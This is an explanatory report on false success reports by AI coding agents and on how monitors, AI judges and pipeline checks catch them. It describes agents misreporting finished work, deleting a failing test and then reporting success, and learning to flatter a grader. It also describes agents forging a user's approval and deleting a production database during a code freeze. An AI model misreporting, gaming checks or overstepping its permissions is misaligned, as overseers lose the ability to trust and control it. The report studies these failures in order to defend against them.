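In a note quoted in the thread, Gupta warned readers that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows commands and had written the technical analysis with the help of AI. WinBuzzer omitted the warning and presented the overwriting as established fact. Slashdot reported that Google had not responded to Mashable's request for comment before publication.

Even the failure of `mkdir` is uncertain, since the agent wrote only that the command "likely failed silently". One commenter wondered whether Gemini's security limits had blocked it, because the new folder lay outside the project. The agent ignored the evidence if `mkdir` printed an error, but was misled if it printed nothing. The AI Incident Database links to Gupta's bug report and to what it calls a purported record of the full session, which may include that output.

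The incident shows that the agent moved a user's files without confirming that the destination existed. Listing the parent folder after `mkdir` would have prevented the loss, whichever of these accounts is correct.

### Actions that the model only described

Sometimes a coding agent reports success when no tool has run. A coding agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, often called a harness, which carries out the model's commands and returns their output. The harness recognises a command by its format. If the model writes a command as ordinary text, the harness does not run it, but the model may continue as though it had received a result.

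Explyt's collection includes several reports that fit this description:

| Agent and date | What the agent reported | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, May 2026 | Commits, pushes, a merged pull request and cleanup | The commands appeared as text, and the session log contained no results for them |
| Claude Code, June 2026 | A note added to a file, with the added text quoted | The model's response contained no tool call |
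| Codex, April 2026 | A commit, and a new pull request made with a tool called `make_pr` | The commit existed nowhere, and the tool was not among the documented ones |

The evidence that these actions never happened is strong, because it is easy to check that a log has no tool result, but it is less certain why models report them. A language model generates text that is likely to follow the text before it, and in a coding session a command is usually followed by a result and then a report. After writing a command, a model may therefore write the result and report itself, even though the command never ran. This explanation is plausible, but the reports don't test it against any alternative.

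In a related case from August 2026, Claude Code wrote a message in the user's name approving a push, then tried to commit and push based on that approval. A permission prompt stopped it. One could call this forgery, but it could also be a more dangerous form of the same error, in which the model generates the user's next message instead of a tool's output.

### Summaries of long sessions

An agent's transcript can outgrow the model's context window, so the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, Claude Code does this when fewer than about 13,000 tokens (short pieces of text) remain. It removes images, groups the messages, has a language model write a summary, and inserts a marker between the old history and the summary.

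According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the main project instructions, stored memory, and up to five files that the agent recently read or edited return in full from disk. A file of more than 5,000 tokens returns only as a path. The handbook's list doesn't include the output of earlier commands, so if a command exited with code 1 three hours ago, the model will have that result only if the summary includes it.

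*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents what can go wrong. On 11 July 2026 its author was using Claude Code to run a script that sent a series of queries to an online service. The failure, as the paper describes it, amounts to this:

```python
results = []
for query in queries:                 # A1, A2, ...
    answer = call_service(query)
    print(query, answer)              # appears on the screen at once
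    results.append(answer)
save(results, "output.json")          # not reached if the script is killed
```

The answers to A1 and A2 appeared on the screen. Then the script exceeded its time limit and the system stopped it with exit code 143, which indicates a termination request (SIGTERM). Claude Code's summary recorded A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results. Claude Code treated these results as fact in the new session, as did Anthropic's separate chat program when the author mentioned them there. When the author later opened the output file, it contained no successful queries.

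The paper attributes the false report to a failure to distinguish what appeared on the screen from what the script had saved. The distinction is real, and any summary that omits exit codes will obscure it. But the evidence is a single incident, which the paper doesn't fully explain. A script killed before it could save anything should have left no results, yet the file held 11 attempts, all of which had failed with an error. These may have come from another run, but the paper doesn't explain them, so we can't tell from the file what happened to A1 and A2.

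The paper's subtitle describes the results as fabricated, which goes too far. According to the paper, the service had answered both queries, so the summary repeated real output but overstated its status.

Three further cases come from the same user within the same two days:

- A database process had been failing for 20 days, and the model reported that it was working.
- The model treated a lookup function as applied although it had never run.
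- The model described a list of files as current when it was weeks old.

These are false successes, but the paper doesn't attribute any of them to a killed process or an error in a summary. They fit the simpler explanation that the agent saw no sign of a problem and didn't look for one. The paper gives steps for reproducing the main failure but doesn't report repeated trials.

A report about Codex in Explyt's collection provides independent support. In August 2026, the agent asked for permission to test whether a computer's display worked after the machine was suspended and resumed. The user never gave permission and no result appeared on any screen, but an automatic summary later stated that the test had passed.

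Such errors may be harder to correct when the summary returns to the model as a user message. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) found that Claude Code stores summaries this way, and that Codex does too when it compacts a session on the user's own machine. A model has good reason to rely on what its user says about the project. Comparing labels could show whether the user label makes a model rely on a summary more.

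Summaries made during compaction are unlikely to explain most false reports, because most sessions are never compacted. *TraceLab* (2026) detected at least one compaction in 9.7% of the sessions it studied, 4.5% for Claude and 18.4% for Codex. Yang and colleagues sampled at most one report per session and found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Even if every compacted session had ended in such a report, compaction would account for only about a quarter of them. This is a rough ceiling because the two samples differ. Compaction could matter far more in very long sessions, since the compacted sessions in *TraceLab* averaged 3.7 compactions each.

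A summary may not be the cause of a false report that follows it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the repository may have changed in the meantime, a tool may have timed out, or the agent may have ignored evidence that was still available. In the case of the killed script, the agent in the later session could have opened the output file but didn't.

### What training rewards

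If reinforcement learning rewards a coding agent only for passing tests, two attempts with identical code earn the same reward, even if one report is accurate and the other describes checks the agent never ran. Such training does not favor accurate reports over false ones.

The incentive to report false success is stronger if an AI judge scores the report without seeing the transcript. The judge will probably score "All tests pass" higher than "two tests still fail", even when the first is false.

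Experiments support part of this argument. In a 2025 paper that Explyt quotes, OpenAI's researchers found that coding agents in training "quickly learn" to alter the testing framework when that is easier than solving the task. SpecBench also cites a rise in exploits after reinforcement learning. These results show that rewards can teach a model to defeat a check, but not that rewards teach it to claim work it never did, because the researchers measured what the models did to the tests and not what they told users.

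The closest evidence on wording comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a simulator that doesn't write software. The simulator is a language model that predicts what a terminal, website or phone would display after an agent's action, so developers can train agents without running the real system. During the simulator's own training, an AI judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward was the average score multiplied by five, which gave a range of 5 to 25.

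The simulator learned to put praise for itself into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

The researchers made three changes. For some of the training data, they added a program that checks the prediction and gives it a score of either 0 or 25. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output could be right, so praise received no points in those cases. They also passed only the marked prediction to the judge, so praise in the model's reasoning could not affect the score.

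The checking program protects less than it may seem to. The researchers combined the judge's score and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1. For example, the judge might give a wrong prediction 15 points, or 20 if it includes praise, while the program gives it 0 either way. If the ratio sets the weight of each score, the praise raises the reward from 13.5 to 18. That is a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 5 under the judge's score alone, so most of the protection has to come from the other two changes.

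The paper gives examples of self-praise but not its frequency, and the judge scored simulated output, not work reports. The examples still show that a model can learn to write assurances of success because a judge rewards them. A coding agent whose reports were scored by a similar judge would have the same incentive. Outsiders can't tell from the agents' behaviour to what extent AI companies train them this way.

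Training can also reduce the problem. According to Explyt, Anthropic claimed when it announced Claude 4 in May 2025 that shortcuts and loopholes were used 65% less than in Claude Sonnet 3.7. The figure is the company's own, compares models that differ in many other ways, and measures how they completed tasks. A model that takes fewer shortcuts has fewer to misreport, but it may still describe an unfinished job as finished.

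### Do agents know that a report is false?

The strongest evidence that a model knew the truth is a transcript in which it states the truth before reporting something different. In Zhang's example, the agent noted that it had deleted a failing test and then reported the job complete. Bad input can't explain that report, since the model had already written the fact it left out.

Leaving the deletion out of the summary doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive. A long session contains hundreds of details, and a summary has to omit most of them. The model may have treated the deletion as one more minor step. A line in the reasoning such as "the user doesn't need to know" would be much better evidence of concealment than a line that only mentions the deletion.

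Several facts suggest that many false reports of success are simple errors. In the `ctest` case, the agent repeated what its tool had reported. Agents also make mistakes that make their work look less successful than it was. A Codex user in Explyt's collection reported that the agent had committed its files correctly and then listed them as uncommitted. A tendency to misreport only to look successful would not explain that mistake. Explyt attributes it to an outdated picture of the session, which could just as easily produce a false claim of success.

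Error is easiest to establish when someone finds the exact mistake. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of several cases in which GPT-5.6, running in Codex, unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model had tried to set up a temporary home folder by redefining `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's own folder, and then deleted the real one. Sottiaux calls this "an honest mistake". These were harmful actions rather than false reports, and the explanation comes from the agent's maker. But Sottiaux identifies a specific command and the conditions under which it goes wrong, so other people can test the explanation.

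An agent's later confession is much weaker evidence, although news reports often quote it. When a user asks why something went wrong, the model reads the transcript and writes a plausible explanation. One commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested giving a model a made-up transcript and asking why it had taken the actions in it. In that commenter's experience, the model gives reasons for actions it never took. If so, a confession shows what the model can infer from the transcript, not what led to the original action.

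The loss of a database on Replit, a service that builds software with an AI agent, shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that the agent had deleted his company's production database, which held its live data. According to the AI Incident Database, the commands were unauthorised and ran during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. WinBuzzer reported that the agent had also created fake data and lied about its tests.

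Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the agent as writing "I violated the user directive", followed by the instruction it had broken, which sounds like an admission of deliberate disobedience. Gemini had confessed to "gross incompetence". Both agents wrote after an upset user had made it obvious that something was wrong, and both described the event in terms that suited the conversation, so we shouldn't conclude from their wording that one was dishonest and the other merely careless.

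The Replit agent could quote the instruction afterwards, so the instruction was evidently available to it. That doesn't show that the instruction influenced the agent when it ran the command. The reason for the fake data is also unclear. A model may fill an empty table with invented records because working programs usually contain data, or to cover up a failure it has detected, and the table could look the same either way.

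Early accounts of the damage were unreliable too. Hackaday wrote that everything was lost because Replit offered no way to restore an earlier version, while WinBuzzer reported that Lemkin eventually got his data back. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised better safeguards, but this response doesn't identify the cause.

### Telling the causes apart

A single transcript will seldom be enough to separate these explanations. Changing one condition at a time can do it, because each explanation predicts a different result:

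| Test | Result that would support the explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the step with the full output and the correct exit code | The false claim disappears | Misleading output |
| Continue a session once from the summary and once from the full transcript | The false claim appears only after the summary | Faulty summary |
| Train two copies of a model on the same tasks, but reward accurate reports in only one | The other copy makes more false claims | Training |
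| Compare the reasoning written before the report with the report | The reasoning states that the work is unfinished, and the report claims that it is finished | Knowing misstatement |

Each test needs many repetitions, since an agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task. Even then, in the last test, reasoning that mentions the gap is evidence that the model had registered it, but the lack of a mention doesn't show that it hadn't, because a model can write a false report without first writing down the truth. If its developers penalised such admissions in training, it might learn to leave them out and still make the same claims.

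Researchers could also avoid relying on the reasoning by giving an agent the same unfinished job twice, telling it once that somebody will compare the report with the log and once that nobody will. An agent misled by a tool has the same wrong information both times, so its claims should stay about the same. If false claims became much more common when nobody was going to check, error would be a poor explanation. The warning might also make the agent check its work more carefully, so the researchers would have to fix the transcript in advance and let the model write only the final report.

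Training differs from the other explanations because it can make them more likely to apply. A model rewarded for finishing quickly may learn not to open the output file, and then be misled by an incorrect summary that it could easily have checked. Correcting the summary would prevent the false claim, but so would training the model to open the file.

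## Why do people and AI judges miss false successes?

People investigate a failed check because it blocks the change, but they move on when a check passes. They therefore repair or switch off a check that keeps failing good changes, while a void check, which passes whether or not the code works, goes uncorrected because it bothers nobody. Its effects also surface late. At TELUS, developers typically reran failed jobs within minutes but successful ones only after hours. Knowing about the problem doesn't guarantee avoiding it either, as Jeon found while writing a paper on it.

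### What a long run of passes shows

A void check passes every change, so after fifty passes in a row it looks dependable. Suppose 10% of a team's changes are broken, and a working check catches 90% of those and never fails a good change. Out of 1,000 changes, the working check passes 910 (all 900 good ones and 10 of the 100 broken ones), while a void check passes all 1,000.

A single pass is therefore weak evidence about the check, but the passes add up. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives:

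```
chance that the check is void after n passes = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.91^n)
```

The 0.05 is the chance that the check is void and so passes everything. The other term, 0.95 × 0.91^n, is the chance that the check works and has passed n changes in a row.

| Passes in a row | Chance that the check is void | Chance that the next change is broken, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 26% | 3.6% |
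| 50 | 85% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 10.0% |

Without any check, 10% of the changes would be broken. After 50 passes in a row, one more pass lowers that only to 8.8%, so a pass has lost most of its value as evidence that a change works.

Planting a fault shows much faster whether a check is void. If somebody breaks the code on purpose and runs the check, a void check always passes, because it can't fail, while a working one passes 10% of the time. One such pass raises the chance that the check is void from 5% to about 34%, as much as 24 ordinary passes would. If the check fails, it isn't void.

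A few void checks can also account for a large share of the broken changes that get through. If 10,000 changes are spread evenly over the team's checks, the working checks receive 950 broken changes and pass 95 of them, while the void checks receive 50 and pass all 50. The void checks are only 5% of the total, but they pass about a third of the 145 broken changes that get through.

All these percentages are invented for illustration, and the result is most sensitive to the share of broken changes. If only 1% of changes are broken, 50 passes raise the chance of a void check from 5% to only about 8%, because a working check also passes many times in a row when programmers are careful. The calculation also assumes that changes are independent, that a check is either void from the start or never void, and that the planted fault is as easy to catch as a real one. If network faults can fail the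 job, even a void check will sometimes fail, so a failure no longer shows that the check works. A check can also work for some faults and be void for others, as CrowdStrike's tests were for field 21.

### People investigate failures and skim successes

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Participants often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and used failing tests to decide which parts of the code to read. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and afterwards they tended to skim its summary or treat its plan as an accurate record of what it had done.

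These habits save time, but several participants pointed out that relying on tests is only as safe as the tests are good. Some were stricter, and one read and approved every line. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The developer has to review the tests as well, even though they were supposed to reduce the amount of review.

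*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a controlled experiment. In the study, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was either correct, had a defect that made the checks fail, or had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the defects that the checks didn't catch, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it.

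The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One didn't review much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". Another described checking closely at first, then becoming "mindless" once the system was doing a good job. These habits are sensible when errors are easy to notice, but a silent defect looks like another success and gives the user a reason to check even less next time.

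People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

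| Feedback after each conversation | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see it | 38% | 48% |

The researchers concluded that, without feedback, models with good and bad records were equally persuasive. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. A developer who relies on a void check is in the situation described in the second row of the table, because a check that never fails provides no such evidence. However, participants would have found it hard to do better, because the researchers chose questions that people find difficult, with an average of 47% correct in a trial where guessing would give 50%, whereas a programmer who suspects a problem can run the code.

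Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated output automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Effort matters in software too, because checking whether a passing result is meaningful can take an afternoon, while accepting it takes one click.

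People can be sceptical of an AI system's recommendations and still miss problems it fails to flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. But the experiment measured only one kind of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. The other kind, overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag, is closer to what happens when a developer sees a green mark.

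### Who reviews agents' changes?

A second reader could catch what the first one missed, but there isn't always a second reader. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. GitHub had no record of a review for 61% of them. By the study's counts, about 16% had a review involving at least one person.

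Those figures suggest that people accept agents' work with little scrutiny, but the contrast with how they treat human work is less dramatic. The researchers also looked at projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. The second, third and fourth rows below show shares of all pull requests, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| In the same projects | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
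|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that were commands to an AI tool | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part in reviewing about three in ten pull requests, whether an agent or a person wrote them, but their comments differed. On agents' pull requests, a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a style error. The rest aren't all careful reviews, since the researchers' method groups "lgtm" ("looks good to me") with detailed criticism. Even when no human review is recorded, the developer who started the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request.

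Telling reviewers that a language model wrote the code seems to have a limited effect. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, a 2026 eye-tracking experiment, software engineers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but didn't review it more thoroughly.

Giving reviewers an AI-written review to start from may not help them find serious faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professionals carried out 72 reviews, some with an automatically generated review and some without. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the generated reviews shifted reviewers' attention and led them to find more minor issues, but not more severe ones. They also didn't save reviewers time or make them more confident. The experiment predates current models, which may write better reviews, but a ready-made list of issues can still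 draw a reviewer's attention away from code it doesn't mention.

### When an AI judge reads the transcript

Since people can't read every transcript, many teams ask another language model, an AI judge, whether the agent succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested how well AI judges do this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. When a conversation ends, a program checks whether the database contains what it should. If the agent told a customer that a $686 refund was on its way but the database has no refund, the task counts as failed.

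Of 9,876 transcripts from eight model families, 1,730 ended in failure. Advani sorted these by the agent's closing message. In 616 the agent claimed success, in 753 it admitted failure or did not claim success, and in 361 the message was unclear.

| Customers of | Failures | Claimed success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| A shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
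| A phone company | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These figures are shares of the failures, and false successes made up about 6% of all conversations. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen often produced arguments that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In the phone company tasks, where the rate is 3%, the simulated customer can check the state of the service independently, whereas airline and shop customers have to take the agent's word. An agent may be less likely to claim a repair that the customer can test immediately. Advani presents this as a hypothesis, since the 3% comes from 15 cases in a single domain that differs from the others in many ways. Some of the gap could also come from the method, because several of the phrases that counted as a claim of success concern refunds,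 orders and reservations. But the method can't explain all of the gap, because even if every unclear case were a false success, the phone company's rate would be 21%, less than half of the airline's.

Advani measured the judges by AUROC, which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and two real ones 0.5 and 0.1, the false success has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

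Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and none exceeded 0.65. The table shows the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, beside GPT-4o.

| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.576 | 0.488 |
| Transcript without the agent's final message | 0.640 | 0.521 |
| Full transcript and a checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 |
| Only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.605 | 0.545 |
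| Full transcript, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 |
| Full transcript and the benchmark's own task specification | 0.632 | 0.529 |

The other three, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, never exceeded 0.573. Adding the specification to the full transcript raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, so more information helped, though not nearly enough. Advani concludes instead that the judges already had enough information and failed to use it, because Sonnet's score with the specification was slightly below its best of 0.640. But that best score came from a prompt without the final message, so the specification was not the only difference between the two prompts.

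### How confident wording misleads a judge

Two of the rows above suggest that the agent's wording misleads judges. Both judges did better when they couldn't see the agent's final message, or any of its prose. False and real successes both end with a sentence such as "your refund has been processed", so a judge that relies on that sentence will confuse the two.

An agent that fails a task may end confidently or admit the problem. The task is incomplete either way, so a perfect judge would rate the two kinds of failure equally and score 0.5 at telling them apart. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they consistently rated the confident failures as more successful. For the three judges that Advani examined more closely, the average gap in ratings was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

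The most direct evidence comes from a small test in which Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to confidently claim success, leaving the rest of each transcript unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). Wording alone can therefore mislead a judge, though it usually didn't in this test.

Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent recorded "success". The analysis leaves out another 1,042 runs in which the same kinds of agent stopped without recording anything. If all of those count as failures, the share falls to about 49%.

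The AppWorld result, which Advani takes as further proof that judges fail, is much weaker evidence than the tau2-bench result. The best judge's AUROC was 0.54. All 200 test runs had failed, half as false successes and half as honest failures, and the prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task. A judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would therefore have scored 0.5. The judges also saw only the agent's calls to the apps, without the apps' responses.

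### What the simple classifiers detected

Advani also trained much simpler programs to spot false successes. One counts the words and pairs of words in a transcript, gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and adds up the weights to get a score. On tau2-bench tasks not in its training data, this program reached an AUROC of 0.85, and a variant built from decision trees reached 0.83. They run in about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge.

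The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the judges received none. The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of the business. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on the shop's, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, the simplest classifier's score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

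Advani claims that a classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each flagged the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. But the published figures are consistent only if false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and nearly half of the judge's. With that many false successes in its test set, a judge that flags 10% of transcripts can find at most about a fifth of them.

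It is fairer to compare each method with picking transcripts at random. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, compared with about 7% expected from random picks. For the judge, 58% of flags were correct, compared with nearly half expected from random picks. The classifier was clearly better, but the "four to eight times" figure is not well supported.

The classifiers' score of 0.95 on AppWorld measures how well they separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, among runs that had all failed. A monitoring system could make that distinction by reading the agent's claim in the database. It would need classifiers that can tell whether the claim is true, and the AppWorld test couldn't measure this because it included no real successes.

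Another reason to doubt the tau2-bench result is how the false successes were labelled. Advani identified them by searching the closing messages of failed conversations for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been". A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them, so they are reasonably accurate. But every false success in the data contains one of these phrases, while real successes may not, so a classifier can score well partly by recognising the phrases. To test for this, Advani trained a classifier on the transcripts without their closing messages, and its score fell only from 0.934 to 0.924 on an easier split of the data. That is reassuring, but a better test would compare the false successes only with real successes that contain the same phrases.

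The classifier flagged only 10 of 50 honest failures whose closing messages were rewritten to claim success. With that change, all 50 count as false successes under Advani's definition.

The models are also old. The newest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the AppWorld agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Those judges did poorly at this task, but nobody has repeated the test with current ones.

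### Checking a report claim by claim

FaithDetector, a newer judge built by Yang and colleagues, did much better on the related task of checking coding agents' work reports. It uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims, compare each with the transcript up to that point, and return a verdict with supporting evidence. Its instructions draw on the researchers' eleven kinds of unfaithful claim, such as reporting a test result that belongs to an older version of the program.

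For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and transcripts and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on the claims that people had already labelled to measure how common unfaithful reports are. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
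| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Share of flags that were right | 91% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines two of these measures, the share of unfaithful claims caught and the share of flags that were right, and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims with the F1 for faithful ones. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because a method that called every claim faithful would be right 79% of the time without catching any unfaithful claims.

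In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the difference, but asking the plain question did not reveal it. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The file was missing before the command ran, and the command normally creates it.

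Both methods had the same records and the same model but followed different procedures, so access to the records can't explain the gap of about 13 points. FaithDetector had to give a verdict on each claim it identified, while a model asked whether it can find any problems may stop after mentioning a few. The researchers counted its silence on an unfaithful claim as a missed alarm. The list of known error types may also have helped FaithDetector. The study doesn't test these parts separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels may share some errors with the detector.

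It is tempting to set FaithDetector's 93% against the 0.64 of Advani's best judge, but the two numbers measure different things on different data. Several conditions changed at once:

| | Advani's judges on tau2-bench | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Five models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Records | The conversation, with tool calls and results | The coding transcript before the report |
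| Question | Did the agent complete the whole task? | Do the records support this claim? |
| Correct answer taken from | The final state of the database | People's reading of the records |

The model probably accounts for a good part of the difference, since GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of the unfaithful claims even with the plain question. Running it on Advani's transcripts would show how much, but no published test has done so. The question also matters, because a judge can check a claim like "All 225 tests passed" against the transcript, while deciding whether a whole task succeeded requires knowing everything the customer wanted and whether each part happened.

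The last row shows a limit of FaithDetector, which compares a report with the records and so cannot detect errors in the records themselves. In the `ctest` case, for example, the agent's claim matched the misleading result it had received, so a judge that saw only that result could reasonably call the report faithful.

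## Which safeguards catch false successes, and what do they cost?

The safeguards below create new evidence by rerunning a check, counting results or inspecting what the work produced, instead of judging the existing transcript. None covers all five ways a false success arises. The table's entries apply when the safeguard itself works.

| Safeguard | Lost exit code | Check never ran | Void check | Weakened check | Unsupported claim |
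|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a new test on the unfixed code | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Plant a known fault in the pipeline | yes | yes | for that fault | for that fault | no |
| Compare the number of checks with the number expected | no | yes | no | deleted tests | numbers only |
| Rerun the command independently | yes | partly | no | no | about that command |
| Protect the tests and hide some | no | no | hidden tests | yes | about behaviour |
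| Read the state back | for actions | for actions | no | no | for actions |
| Block the agent until a command passes | yes | partly | no | no | about that command |
| Sign the build record | no | missing steps | no | no | about what was built |

### Run a new test on the unfixed code

An agent that fixes a bug often adds a test for it. If the test can detect the bug, it fails on the old code:

```bash
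git worktree add --detach ../before main || exit 1   # a copy without the fix
cp tests/test_tax.py ../before/tests/
(cd ../before && python -m pytest tests/test_tax.py); code=$?
test "$code" -eq 1                                   # it must run and fail
```

If a test is run without the fix, an exit code of 0 means that it passes. Requiring an exit code of exactly 1 rejects that result and also rejects a run that found no tests. A fault in the test's setup can still produce a 1, so the instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tell the agent to confirm that the test fails "for the right reason".

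Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often agents' checks fall short of this. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 110 bugs to fix and reran its passing checks on the original code. Of 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% said nothing about the bug, because they passed on the buggy code too. The researchers then compared three conditions:

| Result | No feedback | General reminder | Agent told the result on the buggy code |
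|---|---|---|---|
| Runs whose passing checks all said nothing about the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Runs with at least one check that detected the bug | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Bugs fixed | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| Average time per run | 390 s | 381 s | 440 s |

The extra test runs took a median of 11 seconds per task. They gave reviewers better evidence, but the agent didn't fix detectably more bugs. In a smaller trial with GPT-5.6 Terra, telling the agent the results had no detectable benefit beyond that of the general reminder.

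Xu and Wu only informed the agent. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a stricter design that keeps a test only if it fails cleanly on the unfixed code. The agent gets five attempts to produce such a test, and if none qualifies, the system doesn't use the tests to guide a repair.

A test that fails before an agent's fix and passes after it can still be wrong. In Xu and Wu's study, 26.9% of such tests failed on the developers' own fix. These tests would block a correct solution that differed from the agent's.

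### Plant a fault in the pipeline

Mutation testing checks only the tests. Sending a planted fault through the whole pipeline also checks the shell script, the CI settings and the gate:

1. Open a pull request with a known fault, such as the tax function without the tax.
2. Let the pipeline run as usual.
3. Confirm that the job fails and that the gate blocks the merge.
4. Close the pull request, and raise an alarm if the fault got through.

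A test containing only `assert False` would expose a lost exit code or a skipped job, but not a tax test that checks nothing. Deliberately removing the tax from the code's calculation can expose all three. If the pipeline still passes, trying `assert False` next helps locate the problem.

The interval between trials limits how long a broken gate can go unnoticed. The gate in Jeon's case passed builds for about two weeks. Planting a fault each week of the kind its false-alarm check was supposed to catch would have exposed the problem sooner. Each trial takes one pipeline run and some care to keep the fault out of a release.

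No published study appears to have measured this practice in build pipelines, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The nearest example is in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), where the checking program must reject forged claims of completion and altered records before anyone relies on its verdicts.

### Count the checks and watch the time

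Any gate can count its results, as Jeon's repaired gate does. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) uses the minimum version of this check, which treats a run that finds no tests as a failure. If the gate checks for an exact count, the expected number should come from a list that the agent can't edit, such as the tests on the main branch plus any that the change adds.

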